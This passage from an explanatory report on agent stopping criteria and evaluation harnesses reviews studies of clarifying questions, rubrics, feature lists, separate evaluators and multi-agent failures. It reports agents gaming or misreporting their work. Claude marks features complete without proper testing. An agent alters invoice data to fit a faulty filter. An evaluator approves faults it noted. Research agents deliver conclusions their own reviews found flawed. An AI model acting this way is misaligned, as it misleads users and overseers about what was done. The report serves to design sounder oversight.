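| Boundaries: what the agent may use or change | The filter code and its tests, but no stored invoices | The agent changes the invoices' time stamps to fit the faulty filter |
| Iteration policy: how to choose the next attempt | Record each change and its test result before trying another | The agent repeats a repair that has already failed |
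| Blocked stop condition: when to give up and what to report | If the test database is unavailable, stop and say what is needed | The agent keeps trying until its budget runs out |

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) provides experimental evidence for the last row, using repair tasks with added obstacles that only outside help could remove. Agents nearly always gathered enough evidence to recognise the obstacle, but 34.0% of runs still used up their budget. Giving agents a tool for requesting help cut that share to 6.7%.

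More detail can make a goal worse. OpenAI warns that "fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault is in other software the checkout depends on. "Improve the whole system" is too broad to check. OpenAI suggests having Codex draft the goal from a plain description, then tightening the draft before starting the run.

### Meeting the wording but not the purpose

In July 2026, Trail of Bits described how its engineers revised goals that had let Codex do the wrong work. One of the worst was "find bugs in" a named project. Codex had no way to determine when it was done, so it kept running and reporting bugs with no practical effect. The engineers now usually point Codex to a file that defines which bugs matter. In one of their more precise goals, they ask for exactly one serious bug of a specified kind and tell Codex to stop once it has found one.

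Codex also sometimes returned with "no bugs found". The engineers now treat this as an intermediate result and state in the goal that Codex should continue. This keeps Codex from stopping early, but if there is no bug to find, it can never meet the goal. It may also make Codex more likely to report a doubtful bug. For the Rust programming language, Trail of Bits had two different models check each finding before a person reviewed it.

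Another goal was both to find bugs and to cover the code broadly, and Codex did one much better than the other. The engineers took coverage out of the goal and instead had Codex pick the five most promising areas. They gave each area to a separate session and left a sixth session free to look elsewhere.

The engineers also ask Codex to list ways a lazy model could satisfy the goal in its own draft, then rewrite the criteria to exclude those loopholes. Because Codex tended to skip parts of the code even when told to read all of it, they built a tool that records which lines it has read. This replaces the agent's claim with an environment check, though reading a line doesn't guarantee understanding it.

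A revised request can be too specific. Codex found no similar bugs when the engineers gave it the exact cause of a known one, but it found many when they gave it a one-sentence description, and they reported nine of those. These are one firm's experiences, not controlled comparisons, but they suggest that a goal should define the result strictly and leave the method open.

### Asking instead of guessing

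A user can write a precise goal only for requirements she thinks of. For the rest, the agent has to guess or ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested how much asking helps, using the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent received the original issue.
- **Hidden:** it received a short summary without the important details and couldn't ask questions.
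- **Interaction:** it received the summary and had to question a simulated user who had the full issue.

Interaction raised the share of issues solved by up to 74% relative to the hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. These figures may slightly overstate the recovery, because the simulated user could also name the files to change, which the full issue didn't necessarily include. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained that information on only 12% of issues.

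In a second experiment, the agent received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. Neutral instructions told it to ask if anything was unclear, and strong ones told it that success depended on having all the details.

| Model | Neutral: didn't ask about a summary | Neutral: asked about a full issue | Strong: didn't ask about a summary | Strong: asked about a full issue |
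|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement made Llama ask about almost everything, so its judgement of when to ask didn't improve. Qwen never asked. The summaries were also vaguer than most real issues, which often include error messages or pieces of code, so gaps in real issues may be harder to notice.

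Newer models still miss requirements. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses on 48 tasks. They removed one kind of information at a time or made it vague. An agent succeeded only if it completed the intended task and obeyed all its restrictions.

| Information given | Completed the task | Completed it and obeyed the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
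| Full request | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Missing restrictions | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Part of the drop is unavoidable. An agent that receives a file but no instruction about what to produce can only guess, and agents that asked got no reply. To estimate the value of asking, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked and replaced its result with the same system's average on the full request. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0.0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. If the replaced runs were otherwise typical, these gains imply that agents asked in roughly a third of runs with a missing goal and one in twenty with missing restrictions. A missing restriction is harder to notice than a missing goal because the request can seem complete without it.

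Answering questions also takes the user's time. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had three attempts at each task and succeeded at least once on 47% without the tool and 78% with it. The drop from 100% on the original tasks is partly by design, because agents had consistently failed half of these tasks without the missing detail.

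Pu and colleagues then varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. Over 300 runs, it asked 124 questions when told the user was a busy executive and 266 when told the user was waiting to help. Its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points in the first case and 25.6 in the second. That is a gain of about 0.13 points per question for the first 124 questions and about 0.06 for the other 142.

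Asking the user questions doesn't help much if the agent asks about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users reworded 74 web tasks. The average share of requirements met fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the reworded ones. The nine models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions, but only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. When the researchers forced Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the reworded tasks went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

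In that experiment, some runs scored lower than with the original instruction. In 59.9% of these, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got a requirement wrong, so better questions would probably not have helped much. Another 17.1% lost points only on requirements the user hadn't mentioned, which suggests that missing information wasn't the main problem.

### When to stop asking and start acting

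In *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, Liu and Gottron of Carnegie Mellon University treat the choice between asking another question and answering as an optimal termination problem. The agent must decide when to "stop asking and start acting", so that it has enough information without wasting time on unnecessary questions.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, state the problem mathematically. Let r be the chance of a correct answer if the agent stops after t questions, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the discount for each question. The agent should stop where this value is highest:

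value of stopping after t questions = γᵗ × r

In this invented example, γ is 0.95:

| Questions asked | Chance of a correct answer | Value of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 85% | **0.73** |
| 4 | 87% | 0.71 |

The agent should stop after the third question. If it looked only one question ahead, it would stop after the first, because the second adds almost nothing. But a real agent doesn't know the later rows and has to predict what further questions might reveal.

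Liu and colleagues trained a small model to make this decision in simulated medical interviews. One model questioned the patient, the trained model decided whether to continue, and a third model gave a diagnosis when the interview ended. The training data came in pairs of nearly identical interviews. In one, the last answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, so the correct decision was to stop. In the other, the researchers replaced the last question and answer with less useful ones that left the chance below 30%, so the correct decision was to continue. The trained model also learned from explanations that GPT-4o wrote for each decision.

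The pairs were meant to keep the model from deciding when to stop based on an interview's length rather than the patient's answers. A model trained on ordinary examples had learned to stop as interviews grew longer, while the untrained model rarely stopped at all. The model trained on pairs tended to stop when the patient gave a decisive answer. It chose better stopping points than the other two, including on skin conditions absent from its training, though its advantage there was smaller.

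The benefit of the explanations is less certain. On a test of 102 interviews, a model trained on the pairs alone made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for one also trained on the explanations. Liu and colleagues suspect that the pairs-only model was overfit to familiar kinds of interview.

This method needs a known correct diagnosis to calculate the chance of success. A vague request often has no known correct answer, so an agent would first need another way to judge whether more information had improved its work.

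### Rubrics for open-ended work

A rubric provides one way to judge work that no single test can check. It divides quality into items that a grader can assess separately. Subject experts, the user or a model can write the items, and each item can have a weight:

score = total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items

Suppose a user wants a short report on last year's customer complaints:

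| Item | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| The figures match the complaint records | 1 | 4 |
| The report names the most common causes | 1 | 3 |
| It fits on two pages | 1 | 2 |
| It explains technical terms | 1 | 1 |

After each draft, the harness can have an evaluator calculate the score and send the unmet items back to the agent until the score reaches a threshold. With equal weights and a threshold of 75%, a report with wrong figures passes if it meets the other three items. With the unequal weights, the same report scores 60% and fails, while a report that is only too long scores 80% and passes. The designer can also make accurate figures mandatory, so that a report with wrong figures fails whatever its score.

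One of the benchmarks that Pu and colleagues used counts a run as successful if it passes at least 75% of its checkpoints. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a simulated user wanted a simple dinner from a shop's two-for-one offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The agent's answer met three of the four rubric items, which would be enough to pass under that 75% rule, but the user rated it two out of five and complained about the list of options.

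### How well model-written rubrics match experts'

Experts' time is expensive, so developers would like models to write the rubrics. According to *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), researchers mainly compare these rubrics with expert ones by checking whether the items mean the same thing or whether both rubrics score a set of answers similarly. Matching the items requires judgement. In *RubricBench* (2026), human experts and a model reached an agreement of 0.79 on whether 200 generated items matched the experts' own.

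The evidence so far favours rubrics written by experts over those generated by models, though not by a clear margin in every field. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, reports that generated rubrics fell short of expert ones in existing comparisons, but the models in those comparisons had no reference solution. No one yet knows whether expert review could close the gap at a reasonable cost.

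In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) presents a rubric generator that follows guidance from experts. On two of three benchmarks, its rubrics produced the scores closest to those from expert rubrics. The other generators named most of the experts' items but left out the correct values. Such a rubric might require a report to state a company's revenue growth without specifying that the correct figure is 12%, so a report that said 20% could pass.

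Expert rubrics aren't a perfect standard either. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that human-written answers in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, didn't score highly under its own expert rubrics. Graders can also disagree about whether an answer meets a rubric item. On 367 items from another benchmark, people without expert training agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time, and GPT-5 mini 72.5%. An agent can therefore wrongly decide to stop even when it uses a well-written rubric.

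### When the criterion itself is wrong

An agent that writes the criterion in advance can build a misunderstanding of the request into it. If the agent has written down the wrong behaviour for the date filter, checking more carefully against that criterion won't help, as with Codex's audit of its own work.

A fixed criterion can also penalise an agent for doing what the user wants. In 11.2% of the lower-scoring runs in Li and colleagues' experiment, the agent stopped because the simulated user had asked for a draft or a chance to review. The checker, taken from the original task, counted these stops as failures. Conversely, when agents met every requirement of a reworded task, the simulated users gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the original instructions. Real people's ratings could differ.

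The usual reply is that the user and the agent can revise the criterion as they learn more. The agent can show the user its interpretation before starting, then an early result while changes are still easy to make. For the date filter, the agent might only need to show the user a page with three trial invoices to learn that they also care about the printed report.

An agent shouldn't be free to revise the completion criterion on its own, because it could weaken the criterion until its work passes. It is safer for the agent to propose a change and the user to approve it. During an overnight run, the user may be asleep and unable to respond. The agent can still finish the parts that don't depend on her answer, and it can record a provisional assumption where a wrong guess would be easy to undo. It should wait for her answer before taking a step that is hard to undo, such as sending corrected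 invoices to customers.

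## Building an application over many sessions: feature lists and a separate evaluator

The request "Build a clone of claude.ai" covers hundreds of details that the user hasn't listed. The work is also too long for the model's context window, the text it can read at once, so a harness can split the build into a series of sessions. As in the original Ralph loop, each session starts afresh and has to work out from the files what exists, what works and what is missing.

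Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Justin Young, 2025) describes two ways Claude failed when given this kind of request. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway, leaving the next session with a half-built feature and no notes. Later in a project, a session would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. It could see the existing features in the code, but the code held no record of the features that nobody had started.

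### A list of what doesn't work yet

Anthropic's remedy was to write the missing features down. The first session gets a special prompt, and Anthropic calls it the initializer agent, although its model, tools and harness are the same as in later sessions. It writes a script that starts the application, a progress log, and a list of features with the steps for testing each one. For the claude.ai clone, Anthropic reports a list of over 200 features, all initially marked as failing. In the same format, an entry for the invoice page might read:

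```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Date filter includes the last day of the range",
  "steps": [
    "Create an invoice stamped 31 March at 14:00",
    "Filter the invoice page for 1 to 31 March",
    "Check that the invoice appears"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Each later session then follows the same routine:

1. Read the progress log and the history of changes to the code.
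2. Start the application and run a basic test, such as sending a chat message and getting a reply, in case the last session left something broken.
3. Choose the most important feature still marked as failing.
4. Build that feature and test it in a browser.
5. If it works, change its mark to passing, save the code and update the log.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both Anthropic staff, add in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that another session starts as long as unfinished features remain. The project therefore no longer ends just because it looks complete during one session.

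But each mark is still the agent's own claim. Anthropic found that Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. Claude ran tests on small pieces of code or sent requests straight to the server, and sometimes failed to notice that a feature didn't work for someone using the page. Results improved greatly when Claude was prompted to test as a user would, with Puppeteer, a tool that opens pages, clicks buttons and takes screenshots. Claude still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

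An agent could also shorten the project by editing the list. The prompt allows it to change only the "passes" field and calls deleting or editing tests unacceptable. Anthropic also chose the JSON format shown above over ordinary formatted text because Claude was less likely to overwrite JSON. These measures make tampering less likely but don't prevent it. A harness could compare the list before and after each session and undo any change outside the "passes" field, but this wouldn't show whether a feature newly marked as passing actually worked.

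Even a low error rate matters with so many marks. If 3% were wrong (an invented figure), a list of 200 would include about six features that don't work. A feature can also break long after it has passed, and the basic test at the start of a session covers only the core functions. Anthropic has since published example code with a stricter rule. According to SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents*, the code treats tasks as failed until observable evidence shows otherwise.

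The list can also be wrong. Wilson says the initializer could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

### Wrapping up near the context limit

Some models also stop early because they seem to be running out of context. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic used in the earlier harness, began to wrap up before the work was done as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this behaviour "context anxiety".

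Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, compares two ways of freeing space in an agent's context. Compaction, which Codex and Claude Code also use, condenses the earlier conversation, but Sonnet 4.5 could still wrap up too soon. A context reset starts a new agent with an empty context and a file that explains what the last one did and what comes next. The new agent is far from its context limit, so the limit gives it no reason to finish early. The original Ralph loop has the same advantage.

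Resets take extra time and tokens, and the new agent knows only what is in the handoff file. In its advice on long scientific programming runs, Anthropic considers failed approaches the most important thing to record, because later sessions will otherwise try them again.

Prabaker and Wilson report that Sonnet 4.5 was more aware than earlier models of how many tokens it had used. This may help explain the behaviour. Such awareness is useful near a budget limit, as in Codex, but a run doesn't have to end at a context limit, because the harness can free up space in the context.

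The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Prabaker instead attributes context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and its disappearance to Opus 4.6. The two written accounts agree and are probably right, but none of the three reports how often any model showed the behaviour.

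### Agreeing on "done" before writing code

In the first harness, the agent that built a feature also decided whether it worked. Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would have called it mediocre. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work, although the evaluator is also a language model and tends to rate other models' work generously.

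His harness for building applications uses three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It avoids technical detail, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built on it. The generator writes the code in sprints, short blocks of work that each cover one feature. The evaluator opens the running application with Playwright, another tool for controlling a browser, and clicks through it as a user would. It also checks the server and the database, then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

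The specification is too general to test against, so the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract before each sprint. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator can object that the tests are weak or miss unusual cases, or that the sprint covers too much. They exchange files until they agree, and the generator starts writing code only after that.

For the invoice page, the generator might propose a date filter and a test that uses an invoice from 15 March. The evaluator could point out that this doesn't cover either end of the range and ask for a test with an invoice from the afternoon of 31 March. If the generator then makes the midnight mistake, it fails a test it accepted in advance, so it can't easily decide afterwards that the last day was never part of the job.

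The user takes no part in this negotiation, however, so it may not reveal that the planner has misunderstood the request.

The evaluator also doesn't see the generator's reasoning. Prabaker says his team tried sharing it but preferred a structured handoff, because the reasoning can pass on the generator's mistaken confidence to the evaluator. WebJudge ignores an agent's closing message for a similar reason. The evaluator reports what is wrong with the product and leaves the generator to find the cause.

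### The game maker

Rajasekaran tested the harness by asking for a program for making simple two-dimensional games. The program needed editors for levels and sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects) and a mode for playing the games. He gave the same request to a single agent and to the full harness, using Opus 4.5 for both.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
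| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Specification | The user's request | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Play mode | Characters appeared but didn't respond to input | The user could move a character and play |

The single agent's program looked reasonable at first. In play mode the screen showed characters, a score and a health display, but the arrow keys and the space bar did nothing, which anyone who tried to play would have noticed within seconds. The code meant to connect the characters to the running game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was.

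In the harness run, the planner added features such as animation, sound and an AI assistant for designing levels. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. Anthropic reports that the evaluator's findings were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation. One finding was a faulty condition in the code for the delete key. Another was that the server's rules for matching web addresses were in the wrong order, which could send a request to the wrong piece of code. Prabaker says the second fault had passed the unit tests.

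The finished program still had problems. Rajasekaran's character landed partly inside a platform after a jump, and he got stuck in one level behind a wall that was too high to jump over.

The harness clearly produced the better program, but each setup was run only once, and for the harness's $200 a user could run the single agent 22 times and keep the best result. The two runs also differed in several ways, so the planner, the contracts, the evaluator or simply the extra work could have made the game playable. The evaluator is the most likely explanation, because it launched the game and tried to play it. But a single agent told to press the arrow keys before finishing might have caught the same fault for a few dollars more.

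Rajasekaran also judged both programs himself, knowing which was which. This hardly matters for the finding that a game did not respond to keyboard input, but his view that the harness version looked more polished is less reliable as a result.

### An evaluator that excused what it found

The evaluator didn't work well at first. In Anthropic's early runs, it would identify a real fault, reason that the fault wasn't serious, and approve the work. In Prabaker's account, it found bugs and put them off instead of requiring repairs. Fixed thresholds can't prevent an evaluator from excusing faults it has already noted, because it also chooses the grades. A separate problem was that the evaluator tested superficially and missed bugs that appeared only in less common situations.

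To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and changed its prompt to address them. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable. It still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions, and bugs in features that a user reaches only after several steps.

He gives no error rates for before or after the tuning, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A more sceptical evaluator may also reject more good work, as the Universal Verifier did, and make the generator change something that already worked.

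A harness could have the evaluator answer yes or no for each contract criterion, then automatically fail the sprint if any answer was no. The evaluator might still answer "yes" too easily, but it couldn't record a failed criterion and approve the sprint anyway.

### Design work without a clear end

Whether the arrow keys move a character has a definite answer, but whether a web page looks good doesn't. Rajasekaran had first tried separating the generator from the evaluator on web design, with four criteria:

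- **Design quality:** whether the page feels like a coherent whole.
- **Originality:** whether it shows deliberate choices instead of standard templates.
- **Craft:** whether spacing, colours and type are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can find what they need and use it.

Rajasekaran gave more weight to the first two because Claude already did well on the others. He also showed the evaluator examples with detailed scores that reflected his own taste. The evaluator explored each page in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. The generator then either refined the design or started again with a different one. He ran 5 to 15 rounds for each design, which took up to four hours.

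The scores generally rose and then levelled off, with room left for improvement. But Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also tended to become more complex as the generator responded to criticism. A harness that keeps only the last version may therefore discard a better one. The simplest remedy is to save every version and let the user choose. Keeping the highest-scoring version would help only if the scores matched the user's taste, and Rajasekaran doesn't report how his favourites scored.

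Stopping at the first satisfactory version can also be a mistake. In a run to design a website for a Dutch art museum, the ninth round produced a polished, dark-themed page that was much as Rajasekaran had expected. In the tenth, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways leading to other galleries. A rule that stopped when the page was good enough would have ended the run at round nine. But Rajasekaran picked this example because it was unusual, so it doesn't show that a tenth round is normally worth running.

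Some of the improvement came from the criteria rather than from the feedback. The first versions, made before the evaluator had seen anything, were already noticeably better than pages Claude made without the criteria. The wording of the criteria also affected the style. The phrase "museum quality", for example, made the designs look more alike.

### Less machinery for Opus 4.6

A harness reflects its designer's view of what the model can't do alone, and that view can become outdated. During the project, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work on long tasks with less help. Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by removing so much that he couldn't match the earlier results or tell which parts had mattered, and then he removed one part at a time.

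He found that Opus 4.6 no longer needed sprints. He kept the planner because without it the generator started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator now ran after the whole build instead of after each sprint, and the generator fixed the problems the evaluator found.

He tested this version with a one-sentence request for a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. In its first review, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The single agent had also built a control that didn't work in its game maker.

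Claude also couldn't hear the music. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked, but people who listened to the music judged it poor.

Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone, and is unnecessary overhead for easier tasks. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches half of all serious faults, and each uncaught fault costs the user $200. The review then pays for itself if more than 20% of builds contain such a fault. A better model produces fewer faulty builds on a given task, but people start giving it harder tasks. For a new kind of task, a developer may need to run the evaluator for a while to learn how often it finds faults.

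In both reports, a developer describes its own product, and neither report includes a controlled comparison. Comparing harnesses is hard even within Anthropic because, according to Prabaker, the evaluator's scores are not very comparable across products or runs. Wilson considers the full arrangement suitable mainly for new projects, unless a team adapts and tests it for its existing code. An existing program has its own technologies and design conventions, and the evaluator needs information about them before it can judge a change. Prabaker didn't name any internal production tool that the harness had built from start to finish, but said that Anthropic's staff instead reuse parts of the harness, for example by having one agent fix a bug and another evaluate the fix.

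## Finished subtasks, unfinished goal: teams of agents and staged work

Rajasekaran's planner, generator and evaluator form a small team. Other systems divide a job among more agents, each with its own role, or take a single agent through a fixed series of stages. Each part of the work is then marked "done" separately, but the user may still not get what she asked for. In the game maker, for example, the characters did not respond to the keyboard because the code connecting the program's parts was broken.

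### How agent teams fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent systems. The systems used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

Human experts read about 150 trajectories without a ready-made list of failures. They noted what went wrong and grouped similar cases until new trajectories revealed no new kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled the same samples separately and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) A language model then applied the definitions to the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77, so the frequencies below include some labelling errors.

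The resulting list, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), has 14 types of failure:

| Category | Types |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying a role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing the termination conditions |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
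| Task verification | Premature termination; no or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

Four of these concern how the work ends:

| Type | What happens | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the termination conditions | The agents don't recognise what should end their work and may continue needlessly | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | The agents stop before they have met the objective or exchanged the information they need | 6.2% |
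| No or incomplete verification | The agents skip some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agents check, but the check is inadequate | 9.1% |

Together they make up about 36% of the failures. These are shares of failures, not of runs, and one run can contain several failures. The percentages changed between versions of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, still quotes an older figure of 21.30% for the verification category, which now totals 23.5%.

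### A chess program that only had to compile

ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company. Agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer take a program through design, coding and testing. In Cemri and colleagues' example, the task was to write a two-player chess game in which players type their moves in standard notation, such as Qd4 for a queen moving to d4.

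ChatDev's chess program passed its checks, such as whether the code compiled, but it still had bugs when someone ran it because no agent had tested it against the rules of the game. ChatDev also produced a version that asked players for pairs of board coordinates instead of the requested notation.

Every stage had produced what the next one needed. The designer delivered a design, the programmer delivered code, and the reviewer confirmed that the code compiled. But compiling shows only that the code is a valid program, and the user wanted two people to be able to play chess. The agents could have written one test that enters Qd4 in a position where the move is legal, and another that checks whether the program rejects a move that leaves the player's own king in check. They could have written both without asking the user, since the rules of chess are public.

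### Whether newer teams fail the same way

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of all 14 MAST failure types on current frontier models. The closest study, *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), applies MAST's definitions to teams that adapt how their agents work together, but it uses small models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Research using other lists of failures suggests that how teams finish is still a weak point. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs on tasks that included medical questions, coding and finance. Mistakes in the first round mattered less than what the team did afterwards. Teams failed to correct errors or agreed on a wrong answer, and many of these failures emerged after the agents first saw each other's responses. Pitre and colleagues recommend checking whether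 the team has recovered from its errors before it finalises an answer.

MAST also covers only some of the ways such systems fail. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the reported failures it examined on GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three MAST types, including step repetition, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. The 36% figure is therefore good evidence that teams often end their work badly, but a poor estimate of how often a particular team will do so today.

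### Four routes from finished parts to an unmet goal

Suppose a user asks a team of agents to send one reminder to every customer with an unpaid March invoice. A lead agent divides the job into three subtasks with these completion criteria:

- **C₁:** a file lists every unpaid March invoice.
- **C₂:** a letter template has places for the amount and the due date.
- **C₃:** a mailing program sends one letter for each line of the file it receives.

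The parent goal is

G: every customer with an unpaid March invoice has received exactly one correct reminder.

All three criteria can hold while G is false. For example, a customer with two unpaid invoices appears on two lines of the file and gets two letters. The list is complete, the template is fine and the mailing program meets its criterion, but no subtask's criterion requires that each customer get only one letter.

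A harness that stops when every subtask is marked done relies on a chain of three assumptions:

all marked done → all true when marked → all still true at the end → G

Each arrow can fail, and the last can fail in two ways:

| Route | In the invoice example | Arrow that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A subtask is wrongly reported done | The search returns 130 invoices over several pages, and the agent lists only the first page | First |
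| A later step undoes an earlier one | To test the mailing program, an agent replaces the list with three invented customers and doesn't restore it | Second |
| No subtask covers a requirement | Customers with two unpaid invoices get two letters | Third |
| The parts don't fit together | The list identifies customers by number, but the mailing program expects email addresses | Third |

Better checking of individual subtasks helps only with the first two rows, because in the last two nothing is wrong with any subtask as written.

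A step wrongly treated as finished can mislead the rest of a team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the team gave a confident answer. Information can also get lost when one agent hands work to another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a measurement on SWE-QA, a set of questions about software projects, in which such losses accounted for 41.8% of the failures of a system that used subagents.

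### Ten marks that are each right 95% of the time

If each of ten "done" marks is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Suppose that correct parts also fit together and cover the whole request 90% of the time. The chance of meeting the parent goal is then

0.60 × 0.90 ≈ 0.54

So an agent that looks reliable on every subtask would fail the user almost half the time. For all ten marks to be right in 90% of runs, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

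How often all ten marks are correct depends on whether the errors are independent. It could be as many as 95% of runs if all the errors fell in the same few runs, but only 50% if no two errors ever fell in the same run. Agents that share a misunderstanding tend to make their errors together, which raises the figure, but they are also worse at checking each other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that five workers with the same incomplete evidence can become more confident without becoming any more likely to be right.

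### Research runs that stop after the idea or ignore their own review

A single agent faces the same problem when its work has stages. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues gave agents 100 research tasks based on published papers. Each task described what was known and what was unresolved, but withheld the paper's results. The agent had to propose an idea, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it, all without human help. Eight combinations of harness and model produced 800 runs, averaging 92 steps each.

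One run of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max in Claude Code lasted four turns and about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis, rejected an alternative and stated what would disprove the hypothesis. It then announced that it had completed the idea stage, was stopping, and was ready for its next instruction, but nobody was there to give one. It had written no code and run no experiment, and it scored zero. The agent had completed the first stage, as it said, but it treated the end of that stage as the end of its turn, and the harness allowed the turn to end there.

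Claude Sonnet 5 went through all the stages of the same task and scored only slightly better, at 0.14 out of 1. It simulated 400 farmers selling through private buyers or cooperatives and wrote a complete paper on which arrangement included more farmers. But it had set payment reliability at 0.9 for cooperatives and 0.72 for private buyers, so its assumptions produced the difference. In its own review, the model acknowledged that the paper hadn't shown that real buyers and cooperatives differ.

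Other runs lost their results in between:

- Another Qwen3.7-max run started its forecasting models in the background, then ended its turn by asking what to do next. The harness killed the job, and the agent had saved no result.
- A Gemini 3.5 Flash run did mostly sound work but left two pairs of brackets out of the results file. The scoring program couldn't read the file and gave it zero.
- A third Qwen3.7-max run corrected one half of a formula to match the layout of its weather data and left the other half unchanged. This inflated every error it reported by about 41%, so a forecast error of 26.9 metres became 37.9.

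Early stopping was fairly rare. Together with two related failures, sticking to a failed approach and tinkering with minor settings, it made up about 3% of the failures Fei and colleagues recorded. Far more often, the agent found a serious flaw during its review and delivered the conclusion anyway, which they report in 82.5% of runs.

In one of these, an agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent called the result "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with it. The review stage was finished in the sense that the agent had written a review. The review was meant to lead to corrections in the report, but nothing required the agent to make them.

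The 82.5% is probably less precise than it looks. Fei and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 5 label the runs and told it to describe 25 to 40 separate issues in each, which may have led it to count minor ones. The agent agreed well with experts on 50 runs that they had also labelled (a kappa of 0.75 across all types of failure), but Fei and colleagues are less confident in the group of labels that includes this one. The problem would still be common if the true rate were much lower.

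Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could reject a report until the agent had fixed the flaw or changed the claim, but they didn't test this. Such a rule also wouldn't help with a flaw the agent never noticed or an experiment nobody thought of running.

### Asking about the original request every round

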